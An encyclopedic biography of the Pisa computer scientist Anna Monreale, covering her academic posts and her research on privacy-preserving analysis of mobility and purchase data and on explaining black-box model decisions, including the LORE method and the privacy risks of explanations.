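# Anna Monreale: career and research of a University of Pisa computer scientist

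## Education, academic posts and the KDD Lab

Anna Monreale is a computer scientist and associate professor at the University of Pisa, where she took all three of her degrees and has spent her career apart from short visits abroad. Her research concerns data about people, and she first worked on ways to analyse it without exposing the individuals in it. This approach is called privacy by design because the protection is part of the analysis from the start. Later she also worked on explaining the decisions of machine learning models that are too complex for a person to follow, and in 2018 she co-wrote a survey of the methods for doing so. In *Anna Monreale's Curriculum Vitae*, published in February 2025, she counts more than 100 publications, some of them on other subjects, including social networks that change over time and the habits visible in one person's movements and purchases.

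Monreale has been a member of the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory (KDD Lab), a research group in Pisa, since 2008. The lab's two leaders supervised her doctorate and still write papers with her.

### Data mining and the KDD Lab

Data mining means using algorithms to find patterns in large collections of data. The KDD Lab counts classification, clustering and pattern discovery among its mature tools. A classifier learns from past cases how to assign a new case to a category, such as whether a loan applicant is likely to repay. Clustering groups similar records without predefined categories. Pattern discovery finds recurring combinations, such as products that shoppers often buy together. "Knowledge discovery" is a wider term that also covers preparing the data and judging whether a pattern is useful.

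The lab is one of the older groups in the field, though accounts of its age differ. The lab itself gives 1999, the year its members say they entered data mining. The group was certainly working under its present name by then, and in July of that year the computer scientist Dino Pedreschi, one of its two leaders, announced its website in KDnuggets, a newsletter for data miners. Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, a Milan foundation concerned with responsible innovation, dates the founding to 1994 in its introduction to an interview with Fosca Giannotti, the other leader. The earlier date is possible, since the group could have existed for years before it had a website.

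The lab's institutional partners have changed a little. Pedreschi (1999), in *Pisa KDD Laboratory*, named the university's computer science department and CNUCE, an institute of Italy's National Research Council (CNR). CNR now takes part through ISTI-CNR, its Institute of Information Science and Technologies in Pisa. The European Research Council also lists the Scuola Normale Superiore, another university in the city. Giannotti is a professor there and an associate researcher at ISTI-CNR. The Scuola Normale probably joined because of her, since ISTI-CNR was still announcing her grants as those of its own researcher in 2019.

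Pedreschi and Giannotti lead the lab together, according to the European Research Council and Pedreschi's profile on the KDD Lab website, *Pedreschi Dino*. But ISTI-CNR's page *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining (KDD)* lists Mirco Nanni as head and Giannotti as a research associate, most likely because Nanni runs the institute's own unit within the joint group. The page's list of people includes neither Monreale nor Pedreschi. Pedreschi does belong to the lab, so Monreale's absence from the list is not evidence that she has left.

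Pedreschi received his doctorate in Pisa in 1987 and worked on logic programming, databases and data mining. He won a Google Research Award in 2009 for research on mining data while preserving privacy, two years before Monreale finished her thesis on that subject. Giannotti uses large datasets to study human mobility and social behaviour. She also leads XAI, a project on explaining automated decisions, and Monreale is a member. In 2019 the European Research Council awarded the project 2.5 million euros over five years.

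The lab has moved towards studying people, which helps to explain why it took up privacy. In 1999 the group had business users in mind. Pedreschi wrote about turning extracted patterns into rules that a company could apply directly, and about software that would let analysts combine data mining with ordinary database queries. Human mobility and social networks are now among the lab's main lines of research. In May 2014, for example, it asked residents of the Pisa area to install an app that recorded their journeys, so that it could study the city's traffic. Such records can identify a person even without a name, and Monreale's research starts from this problem.

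### Degrees

Monreale earned a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2004 and a master's degree in 2007, both at Pisa with full marks and honours, according to KDD Lab's *Monreale Anna*. Her master's thesis was titled *Interpretazione Astratta per il pi-calcolo* ("Abstract interpretation for the pi-calculus"). The pi-calculus is a mathematical notation for programs that run side by side and send each other messages. Abstract interpretation is a way to prove facts about every possible run of a program by computing with simplified values, such as the sign of a number instead of the number itself.

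This is the theory of programs, a different field from the analysis of shopping and travel data. She changed fields quickly and was a research associate at the KDD Lab by the following year. Pedreschi, also at the lab, has a similar background, as he lists formal methods, the mathematical study of whether programs behave correctly, among his topics.

She received her doctorate in computer science on 21 June 2011, with Pedreschi and Giannotti as tutors. Her thesis, *Privacy by Design in Data Mining* (2011), proposes ways to build privacy protection into particular kinds of analysis, for individuals and for companies that hand their data to others.

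### From research associate to associate professor

Monreale has been associated with the KDD Lab and ISTI-CNR since 2008, her longest-running affiliation. She is a research associate there rather than an ordinary employee, and associates can have an employer elsewhere, as Giannotti does. CNR's publication archive page, *MONREALE, ANNA*, still lists her under ISTI, with publications up to 2025.

After her doctorate, she held two postdoctoral grants at the university's computer science department. The first, in 2011–2012, was for privacy-preserving ways to monitor human activity in distributed environments, where data sit on many separate devices rather than in one central store. The second, from 2012 to 2014, was for privacy-preserving data mining based on constraints, which are conditions an analyst sets in advance that the results must meet. In its biography of her, the University of Pisa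 says she worked on two European projects in these years but does not name them. The subjects and dates fit two projects on her list: LIFT, on drawing inferences locally in very large distributed systems (2009–2013), and ICON, on inductive constraint programming (2012–2014).

In May 2014 she became an assistant professor on a fixed-term contract. Her next two posts make sense only with some knowledge of the Italian ranks. A law of 2010, number 240, created two kinds of fixed-term researcher, or *ricercatore a tempo determinato*, which Italian academics shorten to RTD and usually translate as "assistant professor". An RTD-A contract lasts three years, and the university can extend it once, for two more. It carries no promise of anything afterwards. An RTD-B contract also lasts three years but leads towards a permanent post, because in the third year the university assesses the researcher for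 promotion to associate professor. (A reform of 2022 began to replace both kinds with a single tenure-track rank.)

Promotion by this route also requires the national scientific habilitation. A national committee for each field examines candidates' publications and records, and certifies those it finds fit for a given rank. Many people who hold the certificate never get the corresponding post. In a 2021 call available through the document-sharing site Law Insider, for example, a business department reserved an associate professorship for an RTD-B researcher at the same university who was in the third year of the contract and already held the habilitation. Computer science departments use the same procedure. The University of Milan's *Procedura valutativa riservata art.24* (2020), for instance, is the notice for one that opened in June 2020.

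Monreale met the condition before she moved from RTD-A to RTD-B in 2017. According to her University of Pisa staff page, *Anna Monreale*, she obtained two habilitations as associate professor in April of that year, one in computer science and the other in information processing systems, the neighbouring engineering field. Each was valid for six years.

The date of Monreale's move from the RTD-A to the RTD-B post is uncertain. Her CV lists the RTD-B post as starting in May 2017 but the RTD-A post as running until November 2017, and these dates cannot both be right. The staff page gives December 2017 for the move. Although the CV is otherwise the better guide, December is much more plausible here. It leaves no overlap, and it makes the RTD-B contract exactly three years long, since she became an associate professor in December 2020. The biographical text on the staff page is also older than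 the CV and was written while she still held the RTD-B post. The CV's date may be wrong because May 2017 is three years to the month after her first contract began. If December is correct, the RTD-A contract lasted about three and a half years and so ran into its extension.

At the beginning of 2020, Monreale was one of 11 temporary assistant professors in the department, which also had 23 full professors, 22 associate professors and 4 permanent assistant professors (University of Pisa, 2021). By the end of the year she had become an associate professor.

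The University of Pisa's staff page still listed Monreale as an associate professor (*professore associato*) in May 2026, and there is no sign of a promotion since. Under the university's rules, a department has to request each professorship from the governing board within a three-year staffing plan, so promotion to full professor does not follow a timetable like the one that ends an RTD-B contract.

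According to the university's biography, Monreale had more than 90 publications, over 3,200 citations and an h-index of 20 as of 2022, meaning that twenty of her papers had at least twenty citations each. It follows that about twenty papers account for more than half of her citations.

### Research visits and the Dalhousie appointment

Two of Monreale's three research visits fell in the last full year of her doctorate. From April to July 2010 she was at the Stevens Institute of Technology in Hoboken, New Jersey. In *About Me*, her page on the department's website, she describes herself as a visiting student there under the supervision of Wendy Hui Wang. The visit led to joint publications with Wang on the mining of outsourced data, and the two were still publishing together on the subject in 2020. In October 2010 Monreale visited the group of Yücel Saygın, a specialist in data privacy, at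 Sabancı University in Istanbul. She mentions this stay in her CV and on the staff page, but not in the shorter biographies.

Her third visit was her first outside a computer science department. She spent July 2014, two months into her first assistant professorship, with Monica Wachowicz at the People in Motion Lab of the University of New Brunswick in Fredericton, Canada. The lab is part of a department of geodesy and geomatics engineering, which covers measuring and mapping the Earth's surface, and it shares the KDD Lab's interest in how people move. The KDD Lab's profile of her dates the visit to 2013, but her CV, the staff page and her own departmental page all give 2014, which is almost certainly right.

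Monreale gained a second Canadian connection in 2022, when the Faculty of Computer Science at Dalhousie University in Halifax appointed her adjunct professor. Universities generally give this title to scholars whose main post is elsewhere, and she kept hers in Pisa. The appointment appears in her University of Pisa biography but not in her February 2025 CV, so it is unclear what it involved or whether it continues.

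### Early awards

Monreale received her awards in the years just after her doctorate. ISTI-CNR gave her its prize for young researchers, in 2013 according to the University of Pisa and in 2014 according to the KDD Lab. Her CV has no list of awards. The earlier date is somewhat safer because the lab's profile seems to have the wrong year for New Brunswick. But the lab calls the prize "Young++", so the two entries may conceivably refer to different categories or even different awards.

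Also in 2013, she was a finalist for the Cor Baayen Award, which ERCIM, a European consortium of research institutes in computing and mathematics, gives each year to a promising young researcher. Julien Mairal of the French institute Inria won the award, and two other candidates received honorary mentions. Monreale was among the thirteen remaining finalists.

In 2014, Ann Cavoukian named Monreale a Privacy by Design Ambassador for applying privacy by design to data mining. Cavoukian originated the idea and served three terms as privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada. The title was more an invitation to join a campaign than a competitive prize. When another researcher joined the growing group in April 2014, Dalhousie University (2014) explained that ambassadors commit to advocating privacy protection in technology, working processes and physical design.

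A year later, the Data Transparency Lab awarded her a grant under its 2015 programme for a planned project, "Privacy-aware ecosystem for data sharing".

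## Protecting people in data about movements and purchases

Monreale argued in her doctoral thesis that simply deleting names, addresses and phone numbers from a dataset before sharing it does not make it anonymous. Digital records describe people's lives in so much detail that someone who already knows a little about a person can often work out which record is theirs. Researchers had proposed stronger methods, which blur or alter the data, but Monreale pointed out that none of them could handle every kind of personal data and still support every kind of analysis.

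Her answer was to design protection for each case instead of looking for a general method. The designer first decides which data need protection, what an attacker might already know and which analysis the data have to support. The designer can then keep the attacker's chance of success below a stated limit and measure how far the results differ from those of the original data.

Ann Cavoukian's general principle of privacy by design, from the 1990s, was that organisations should prevent privacy problems instead of repairing them. Monreale, Rinzivillo and colleagues (2014) observed in *Privacy-by-design in big data analytics and social mining* that in many settings it was unclear how to apply the principle. They added a procedure for applying it to data mining, with worked examples.

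### Linkage attacks and k-anonymity

Much of this work concerns trajectories, the sequences of places that a person visits. Monreale had used such data in WhereNext, a location predictor that she presented with Fabio Pinelli, Roberto Trasarti and Giannotti at the KDD conference in 2009. It extracts common routes and typical travel times from the past journeys of everyone in an area, and uses them to predict where a moving person or vehicle will go next.

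In a linkage attack, someone identifies the person behind a nameless record by matching it with outside knowledge. In an ordinary table, the match usually relies on attributes that look harmless. Monreale, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Requirements for Privacy and Anonymity*, cite the finding that postcode, sex and date of birth together uniquely identify 87% of the US population. A data holder can make those columns less precise and leave the private ones, such as illnesses, unchanged. Trajectories can't be divided this way, because any place in them may identify the person, reveal something private, or both.

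An invented file of five journeys shows the problem and one remedy.

| Record | Original journey | Released journey (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mall, park, station, court | mall, park |
| 2 | mall, park, library | mall, park, library |
| 3 | mall, park, library, gym | mall, park, library |
| 4 | station, clinic | station, clinic |
| 5 | station, clinic | station, clinic |

A colleague knows that Ada is in the original file and saw her at the mall, then in the park, then at the station. Only record 1 fits, so the colleague learns that she went on to court. If the colleague had seen her only at the mall and in the park, three records would fit, and a guess would be right one time in three.

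The remedy is k-anonymity, which hides each person among at least k people who look the same to the attacker. Monreale and her co-authors adapted it to sequences. They call a sequence "k-harmful" if it occurs in the data at least once but fewer than k times. In the released file, every such sequence must either be removed or occur at least k times. For k = 2, this means deleting the station and the court from record 1 and the gym from record 3. Every remaining sequence then occurs at least twice, so the attacker has at most a one-in-two chance of identifying a person's record from any clue.

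Data that satisfy k-anonymity can still reveal where a person went, as records 4 and 5 show. Someone who knows that Ben went to the station cannot tell which of the two records is his, but both lead to the clinic, so they learn that he went there too. The 2011 report also describes this weakness, under the name "homogeneity attack".

### Publishing trajectories

Real GPS traces are so precise that two are almost never identical, so enforcing k-anonymity on the raw points would delete nearly everything. In *Movement Data Anonymity through Generalization* (2010), Monreale, Andrienko and colleagues solved this by first generalizing the journeys to make them comparable. Two of her co-authors, Gennady and Natalia Andrienko, worked at the Fraunhofer institute IAIS in Germany.

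The method first divides the map into cells. It takes the characteristic points of each journey (the start, the end and any significant turns and stops) and groups those that lie close together. The centre of each group becomes the centre of a cell, and every other spot on the map belongs to the cell whose centre is nearest (a Voronoi tessellation). Cells are small in places with many such points and large in empty countryside, whereas a fixed grid would use the same size for both. According to the survey *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019), the grouping also ensures that a minimum number of journeys passes between neighbouring cells.

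Next, the method replaces each journey with the list of cells it crosses, in order. This makes re-identification much harder, since many different journeys produce the same list. The method then enforces k-anonymity by removing or changing the lists that are still too rare.

The team tried this on one week of journeys by 17,000 private cars in Milan. *Privacy by Design for Mobility Data Analytics* (Pratesi, Monreale and Pedreschi, 2018) gives the results for k = 20, which in theory limits an attacker's chance of success to one in 20. In practice the chance was below one in 1,000 for 95% of attacks, presumably because most clues fitted very many journeys or none. The limit of one in 20 still matters for drivers targeted in the other 5% of attacks.

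The authors decided in advance to analyse the data by clustering journeys along similar routes, such as those of commuters. The ten largest clusters looked much the same on the map before and after the transformation. The authors also compared the clusters numerically, by recall (whether the members of an original cluster stay together) and precision (whether outsiders join them). As k rose, recall held up but precision fell. The transformation makes each journey more like its neighbours, so stray journeys that the original analysis had set aside as noise end up inside clusters. A traffic planner could probably trust the main routes in such data more than the number of cars on each.

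*Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* points out that the method also discards the times of the journeys and keeps only the order of the cells. The released data can therefore show where commuters drive but not when the rush hour begins. The method's authors say the data are also unsuitable for a service that needs a particular person's route.

In *C-safety* (2011), Monreale, Trasarti and colleagues developed a separate method for the clinic problem. It works on journeys recorded as kinds of place, such as restaurant, gym or hospital. An expert arranges the places in a tree of broader and narrower categories and marks the sensitive ones. The method then groups journeys and replaces their ordinary places with broader categories until all the journeys in a group look alike. If an attacker could still infer a sensitive place with a probability above a chosen limit c, the method replaces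 that place with a broader category too.

The test used the same Milan data, with c set at 0.3. Across 10,000 attacks by someone who knew five of the places a person had visited, the average probability of disclosure was 0.07. More than 75% of the patterns in the original data still had a counterpart afterwards, but a pattern counted as preserved no matter how vague it had become.

### Outsourcing the analysis of purchases

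A supermarket chain without its own data miners can pay another company to find out which products its customers buy together. The chain wants to keep both the data and the results secret, since a competitor could use them. In 2013 Monreale, Giannotti and Pedreschi published a solution with Wendy Hui Wang, whom Monreale had visited at the Stevens Institute, and the database researcher Laks Lakshmanan.

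The chain first replaces each product with a code. This is weak on its own, because Monreale and colleagues assume an attacker who knows exactly how often each product sells. If milk is the only product that sold 1,000 times, the code that occurs 1,000 times must be milk. The chain therefore adds fake purchases until every code occurs as often as at least k − 1 others. If bread sold 980 times, 20 fake baskets containing bread bring it level with milk. For k = 2, the attacker can then only guess which of the two codes is milk and which is bread.

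The outside company's server receives coded baskets, with the fake ones unmarked, and returns coded patterns with inflated counts. The chain keeps a compact record of the fakes, so it can translate the codes and subtract the excess. For example, it corrects 1,000 occurrences of bread to the true 980. The same subtraction works for combinations of products. Because fake baskets can only raise a count, the server's results include every combination that is really frequent, and the chain recovers exact results. An earlier scheme by other researchers could recover only approximate ones.

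The authors tested the scheme on sales records from Coop, then the largest supermarket chain in Italy. Decoding the results took at most about a tenth of the time that the mining took, so outsourcing still saved the chain most of the work. The protection was also better than the theoretical minimum, because combinations of products are generally harder to guess than single ones. But the guarantee assumes that an attacker knows only how often single products sell. It does not cover an attacker who also knows how often customers buy two products together, which a rival chain could estimate from its own sales.

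### Measuring the risk before changing the data

An analyst with a fixed purpose sometimes needs far less data. The 2014 paper examines an existing method that used mobile phone records to estimate how many people in Pisa were residents, commuters or visitors. These records contain the place, time and length of every call, but the estimate needs only the number of days on which each person phoned from the city in a given part of the week. The authors proposed that the phone company compute these totals and hand over nothing else. The estimate stays the same, and the analyst never sees where in the city anyone went. Some risk remains, and in simulated attacks it grew with the number of weeks of calls the attacker already knew.

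*PRUDEnce* (Pratesi, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) turned such comparisons into a general procedure. A company that holds data prepares several versions of it for a planned service, for instance with coarser or finer map squares. It simulates attacks on each version, calculates the risk to every person and chooses the version that best balances risk and usefulness. It then alters or removes records, but only those of people whose risk is too high. The paper describes PRUDEnce in almost the same words as the project for which Monreale won her Data Transparency Lab grant, although it credits only SoBigData, a European project.

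The probability of re-identifying a person from a given clue is the number of that person's records that fit the clue, divided by the total number of records that fit. The person's risk is the highest probability across all the clues the attacker might have. Pratesi and colleagues illustrate their data format with five imaginary drivers and the areas where each parks at least three times. In the table, the attacker knows one of a driver's areas and the number of visits there, and counts any record with at least that many visits to the area as a possible match.

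| Driver | Parking areas (visits) | Fewest records that fit a clue | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | B2 (5), D2 (4), C1 (3) | 1 | 1 |
| Purple | B2 (4), D2 (3) | 2 | 1/2 |
| Green | D1 (4), D2 (3) | 1 | 1 |
| Pink | C2 (3) | 2 | 1/2 |
| Orange | C2 (3) | 2 | 1/2 |

Purple and Green each parked three times in D2, and Blue parked there four times. Purple's three visits to D2 therefore fit three records, which gives a probability of 1/3. Purple's four visits to B2 fit only Purple and Blue, which gives 1/2. Purple's risk is the higher figure, 1/2. If the company accepts risks up to 1/2, it can release the records of three of the five drivers (60%) but only four of the nine parking areas in the list (44%), because the drivers at risk have the longer records.

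The authors found the same tendency among real drivers, using an insurance-data company's data on 38,259 cars in Tuscany over 30 days in 2011. For a parking service, they selected 3,780 drivers with journeys ending in Pisa, prepared 15 versions of the data and simulated nine attacks on each. An attacker who knew two of a driver's places was much more dangerous than one who knew only one. Knowing a third place added little to the danger because most drivers had only two frequent places, probably home and work.

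Whole journeys with times, however, remained risky in almost every version, even with times rounded to five hours, and the authors concluded that nobody should release them without strong further protection. Lists of busy roads carried little risk for most people, but a strict limit also ruled out much of this data. If the company insisted on a risk below about 45%, the share of the road data it could keep fell from 90% to 15%.

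Testing every possible clue takes a lot of computing. A person with 50 known places offers 50 clues of one place but 19,600 clues of three. Roberto Pellungrini, then Monreale's doctoral student, worked on this problem with her, Pratesi and Luca Pappalardo. They calculated the risk for some people in full and trained a machine learning model to predict it for others from simple features of their movements, such as how far they travel and how many places they visit. Pellungrini developed further models of this kind of risk in *Modeling & Predicting Privacy Risk in Personal Data*. Prediction is faster than full simulation, but if the model wrongly rates someone as safe, the company releases that person's data unprotected. A model trained on the risk from one kind of attack also needs retraining for another.

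### What if the attacker knows more?

All these guarantees depend on the kind of attacker the designer had in mind. Monreale and colleagues concede that a defence against someone who roughly knows a person's movements may fail against someone who has followed that person and knows the exact places.

The 2011 report had already given an answer, in two parts that are in some tension. The first is that protection should fit the situation, because planning for an unrealistically well-informed attacker damages the data needlessly, and people differ in how much privacy they expect (the report's example is a famous actor, much of whose life is public anyway). The second is that designers should assume as few limits as possible on what an attacker may know. The trajectory method follows the second part by assuming that the attacker may have observed any part of a journey, which makes its guarantee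 considerably stronger than the general concession suggests.

Another approach, differential privacy, needs no assumption about what the attacker knows. It requires that a published result be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. If two datasets differ in one record, the probability of any output may differ between them by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the probabilities differ by at most about 11%, and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The usual technique is to add random noise in proportion to how much one record can change the answer.

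Monreale, Wang, the Andrienkos and others applied this to traffic monitoring in 2013. Each car counts its own moves between neighbouring map cells, adds noise to every count and sends the result to a central station, which adds up the counts from all the cars. The noise largely cancels out in the totals, and in a test on cars around Pisa the traffic flows stayed close to the true ones even with the strictest privacy setting.

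Pure differential privacy sometimes produces very large errors or negative counts, so the authors limited the noise. A true count of 4, for example, can become anything from 0 to 8. They acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee, and measure the loss with a second parameter, δ. The loss seems serious for rare journeys, because a count of zero always stays zero under this rule, and anyone who sees a different count therefore knows that the car made that move at least once.

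Pratesi (2017), in *Privacy Risk Assessment in Big Data Analytics and User-Centric Data Ecosystems*, proposed three more transformations based on differential privacy, which can protect data before they leave the person who produces them. But a year later, the PRUDEnce paper warned that differential privacy can damage data needlessly because it sets the noise for the worst imaginable dataset rather than the actual one. PRUDEnce instead calculates the risk for a range of attackers, from one who knows a single place to one who knows everything the company plans to release about a person.

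This is an improvement because a company can see how quickly the risk grows with the attacker's knowledge. If the company keeps a record of its earlier releases to a customer, it can also test a new release together with them. Pratesi and colleagues left a harder case for future work, where several companies publish data about the same people without knowing of each other's releases. PRUDEnce also counts only exact matches, so it can underestimate the risk from an attacker who works with approximate ones. Someone still has to define the attacks, which the researchers call a critical step that requires expertise.

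## Explaining machine decisions without exposing personal data

Around 2018 Monreale and her colleagues began working on a second problem with the use of personal data. Banks, employers and courts were relying on models trained on past records, and many of these models were black boxes, too complex for people to follow. Someone denied a loan by such a model cannot check the reason. If the past decisions were biased, the model may repeat the bias without anyone noticing. Three of the group, Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini, had published on discrimination in data mining in 2008, and the new work reused some ideas from that field.

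The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, added a legal reason to explain automated decisions. It requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of certain decisions of this kind. Scholars disagree about how much this demands. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the regulation contains no right to an explanation. The Pisa group set out to make such explanations possible regardless.

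Riccardo Guidotti, a computer scientist at ISTI-CNR and the university, was first author of the main papers, which he wrote with Monreale, Ruggieri, Turini, Pedreschi and Giannotti. The earliest papers came before Giannotti's XAI project, which later helped fund research on the privacy risks of explanations.

The group began by classifying existing explanation methods in *A survey of methods for explaining black box models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018), mainly by the problem they solve. Some methods explain the whole model (a global explanation), and some explain one decision (a local explanation). Others inspect a single aspect of the model, such as how its output changes with a person's age. The rest avoid the black box by building a model that people can follow from the start. The survey also classified methods by the form of the explanation, the type of black box and the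 type of data.

*Explaining Explanations* (2018), an outside overview from the same year, adopted none of this in full but called the survey "a meaningful contribution" for finding similar problems and approaches. The survey is now mainly a record of the field's early years. Several of Monreale's colleagues wrote a successor without her, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021). It grouped methods by the type of explanation they return and tested them against each other.

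### How LORE explains a refused loan

The group's own method, LORE ("local rule-based explanations"), explains one decision at a time. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) start from the idea that a model may be very complicated overall but fairly simple in how it treats similar people. LORE doesn't need access to the model's code or training data, only the ability to submit as many cases as needed and see the decisions.

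Suppose that a bank's model refuses a loan to a clerk aged 22 with an income of 800. LORE first creates artificial applicants who resemble this one, using a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with many copies of the applicant. In each round it swaps some values between copies, replaces others at random with values that occur in real data, and keeps the cases with the highest scores. The score of an artificial case z, compared with the real applicant x, is

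score(z) = S + (1 − d(x, z)) − C

Here S is 1 if the black box decides both cases the same way and 0 if it does not. The distance d runs from 0 for identical cases to 1 for very different ones, and C is 1 if z is an exact copy of x and 0 otherwise. An artificial applicant at distance 0.1 scores 1.9 if the bank also refuses them and 0.9 if it accepts them. An exact copy scores 1.

LORE then runs the search again with S reversed, so that it rewards similar applicants whom the bank accepts. In the experiments, each run produced 500 cases. This balance matters because a random sample around the applicant might contain hardly any acceptances, and so give little evidence of where the bank's decision changes from refusal to acceptance.

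Next, LORE fits a decision tree to the 1,000 cases and the black box's decisions on them. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether the applicant is older than 25. Each answer leads to another question or to a decision. The applicant's path through the tree gives the reason for the refusal: the applicant is 25 or under, works as a clerk, and has an income of 900 or less.

In the example tree, four paths end in a loan. The counterfactual rules come from these paths and state what would have to change to reverse the decision.

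| Path to a loan | What the applicant would have to change |
|---|---|
| 25 or under, clerk, income above 900 | Income |
| Over 17 and up to 25, another job | Job |
| Over 25, another job, income up to 1,500 | Age and job |
| Over 25, income above 1,500 | Age and income |

LORE keeps the paths with the fewest changes, which here are the first two. The applicant learns that a slightly higher income or a different job would have been enough.

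### How well LORE worked

Guidotti and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. One holds 48,842 records for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, and another holds 1,000 German credit records. The third covers over 10,000 defendants whom COMPAS, an American risk-scoring program, had rated for risk of reoffending. On each dataset they trained three kinds of black box: a neural network, a support vector machine and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

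They compared LORE with LIME, a well-known method that fits a simple weighted formula to random cases near the one in question. They mainly measured how often each method's simple model agreed with the black box about the person concerned. LORE did better in six of the nine combinations of dataset and black box. Its largest lead was for random forests on the COMPAS data, with 94% agreement against 83%. LIME did clearly better for neural networks on the income data, with almost 100% against 92%. The comparison gave LIME an advantage, because they tried it with two to ten features and used its best score.

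Local trees also imitated the black box more closely than a single tree for everyone did. On the German credit data, the local trees scored 0.99 out of 1 for reproducing the black box's decisions on their artificial cases, while the single tree scored 0.57 on the cases it had to imitate.

The counterfactual rules were much less reliable, which is a serious weakness because they are LORE's main advantage over LIME. When the researchers changed a person's data to follow one of these rules, the black box's decision matched the tree's new decision only 59% of the time. In about four cases out of ten, the applicant could have followed the advice and still been refused. The other methods the researchers tried for generating cases scored 50% or less.

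Explanations also varied between runs because the artificial cases are partly random. Monreale and her colleagues explained the same case ten times and measured how consistently the rules used the same features, with 1 meaning complete agreement. For neural networks on the German data, LORE scored 0.69 and Anchor, a rule-based method by LIME's developers, scored 0.53. Even with LORE, a customer who asked the bank twice might get two different reasons.

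The authors also considered rules easier to understand than LIME's weights. This is plausible, but they left testing it on people for later. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues presented the method again in a 2019 journal article, *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black Box Decision Making*.

### A more stable successor

The 2018 version handled only data in tables and decisions with two possible outcomes. It could also suggest impossible changes. One explanation of a high COMPAS score listed being African-American as part of the reason and being Native American as a change that would lower the risk. This could alert a judge or an auditor to discrimination, but the defendant could not make that change.

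Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2024) addressed these limits in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*. The user can now list features that must stay fixed, such as age, sex and race. For one young defendant, the only remaining ways to a lower rating were fewer prior arrests or a longer gap between screening and arrest. The new version also accepts images, texts and decisions with several outcomes. It submits each changed case to the black box and discards it if the decision stays the same, which solves much of the problem of unreliable advice.

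To make explanations more stable, the method generates five sets of artificial cases instead of one, fits a tree to each and merges the trees. A variant skips the merging and trains one new tree on the output of the five. The table gives averages over all the datasets and black boxes tested. Lower is better in the first two rows, and higher is better in the others.

| Measure | LORE | Successor | Variant without merging |
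|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between explanations of similar people | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| Difference between repeated explanations of one person | 0.259 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Share of nearby cases the rule covers | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Share of covered cases the rule gets right | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The successor is clearly more stable than LORE, but its rules are wrong about nearly a quarter of the cases they cover. The authors prefer it because it has the best average of the last two rows. The variant without merging seems better for someone who wants to know why a bank refused a loan, because its rules are almost always right and it is nearly as stable. Both versions are slow. The successor took more than five minutes per explanation on average, although the authors had not tried to make it fast.

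Fixing some features also raised the average number of changes needed to reverse a decision, from 1.3 to 2.2 on the income data. *Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models* reports that SHAP, a rival method that gives each feature a share of the credit for a decision, varied much less between repeated runs (0.017). However, SHAP's explanation can change with the background data that the user chooses for comparison.

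Monreale and her colleagues also used local explanations to build global ones. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) starts with rules that explain individual decisions and merges them step by step into a smaller set that describes the whole model.

### When explanations reveal the training data

A model can retain traces of the people whose records it was trained on. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a certain disease, confirming that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. The attack is possible because models often behave slightly differently on records they were trained on, for instance by giving more confident predictions. The attacker trains an imitation of the model on known records to learn how to recognize this difference,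 then looks for it in the real model.

An explanation reveals more about the model. Shokri, Strobel and Zick found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) that some explanations computed from a neural network's internal workings leak a significant amount about individual training records. Monreale studied simpler models that imitate the black box, such as LORE's trees. She worked with Francesca Naretto, a Pisa researcher whose doctoral thesis combined privacy and explanation. In *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global Explainers* (2022), they reported that a global explanation, in which a tree imitates the whole model, increases privacy exposure.

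A later, larger study, *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* (Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti, 2025), presents REVEAL, a procedure that attacks a black box and its explainer separately and compares the results. REVEAL resembles the risk assessment that Monreale had helped to develop for mobility data, but the attacker has access to models instead of the data.

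The researchers used three datasets: the income data from the LORE tests, 150,000 records on bank customers, and 30,000 artificial records. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each dataset. The global explainer was TREPAN, a method from the 1990s that fits one decision tree to the black box's decisions on an enlarged version of the training data. The local explainer was LORE. Because each LORE tree describes only a few similar cases, the researchers attacked many trees and combined the most confident answers by majority vote.

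They ran three versions of the attack. The original uses the probability the model gives each possible outcome. A "label-only" version needs just the final decisions and some statistics about the data, and relies on how often small changes to a record alter the decision. The third, ALOA, which Monreale, Naretto and Simone Rizzo had published in 2023, works like the label-only attack but needs only the number of variables in a record instead of statistics. The experiments also varied the attacker's knowledge. In the favourable setting the attacker had slightly altered data of the same kind as the training data, and in the more realistic one only random data.

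The main measure was recall, the share of real training records that the attack identified. The table shows recall for the original attack with random data.

| Dataset | Black box | Attack on the black box | Attack on the global tree | Attack on LORE's trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | Random forest | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Incomes | Neural network | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Artificial | Random forest | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
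| Artificial | Neural network | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Bank | Random forest | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Bank | Neural network | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The last figure for LORE is doubtful because the difference printed beneath it in the paper implies a recall of 0.10. Several other printed differences for LORE also contradict the recall figures, and some have the wrong sign.

Overall, across all attacks, datasets and settings, TREPAN's global tree had a higher recall than the black box in 31 of 36 comparisons. LORE did in at most 11 of 36, mostly with the original attack. This is probably because TREPAN learns from the training data itself, while LORE learns from artificial cases. An organisation that wants to explain its decisions would therefore do better to give people individual reasons than to publish a tree of the whole model.

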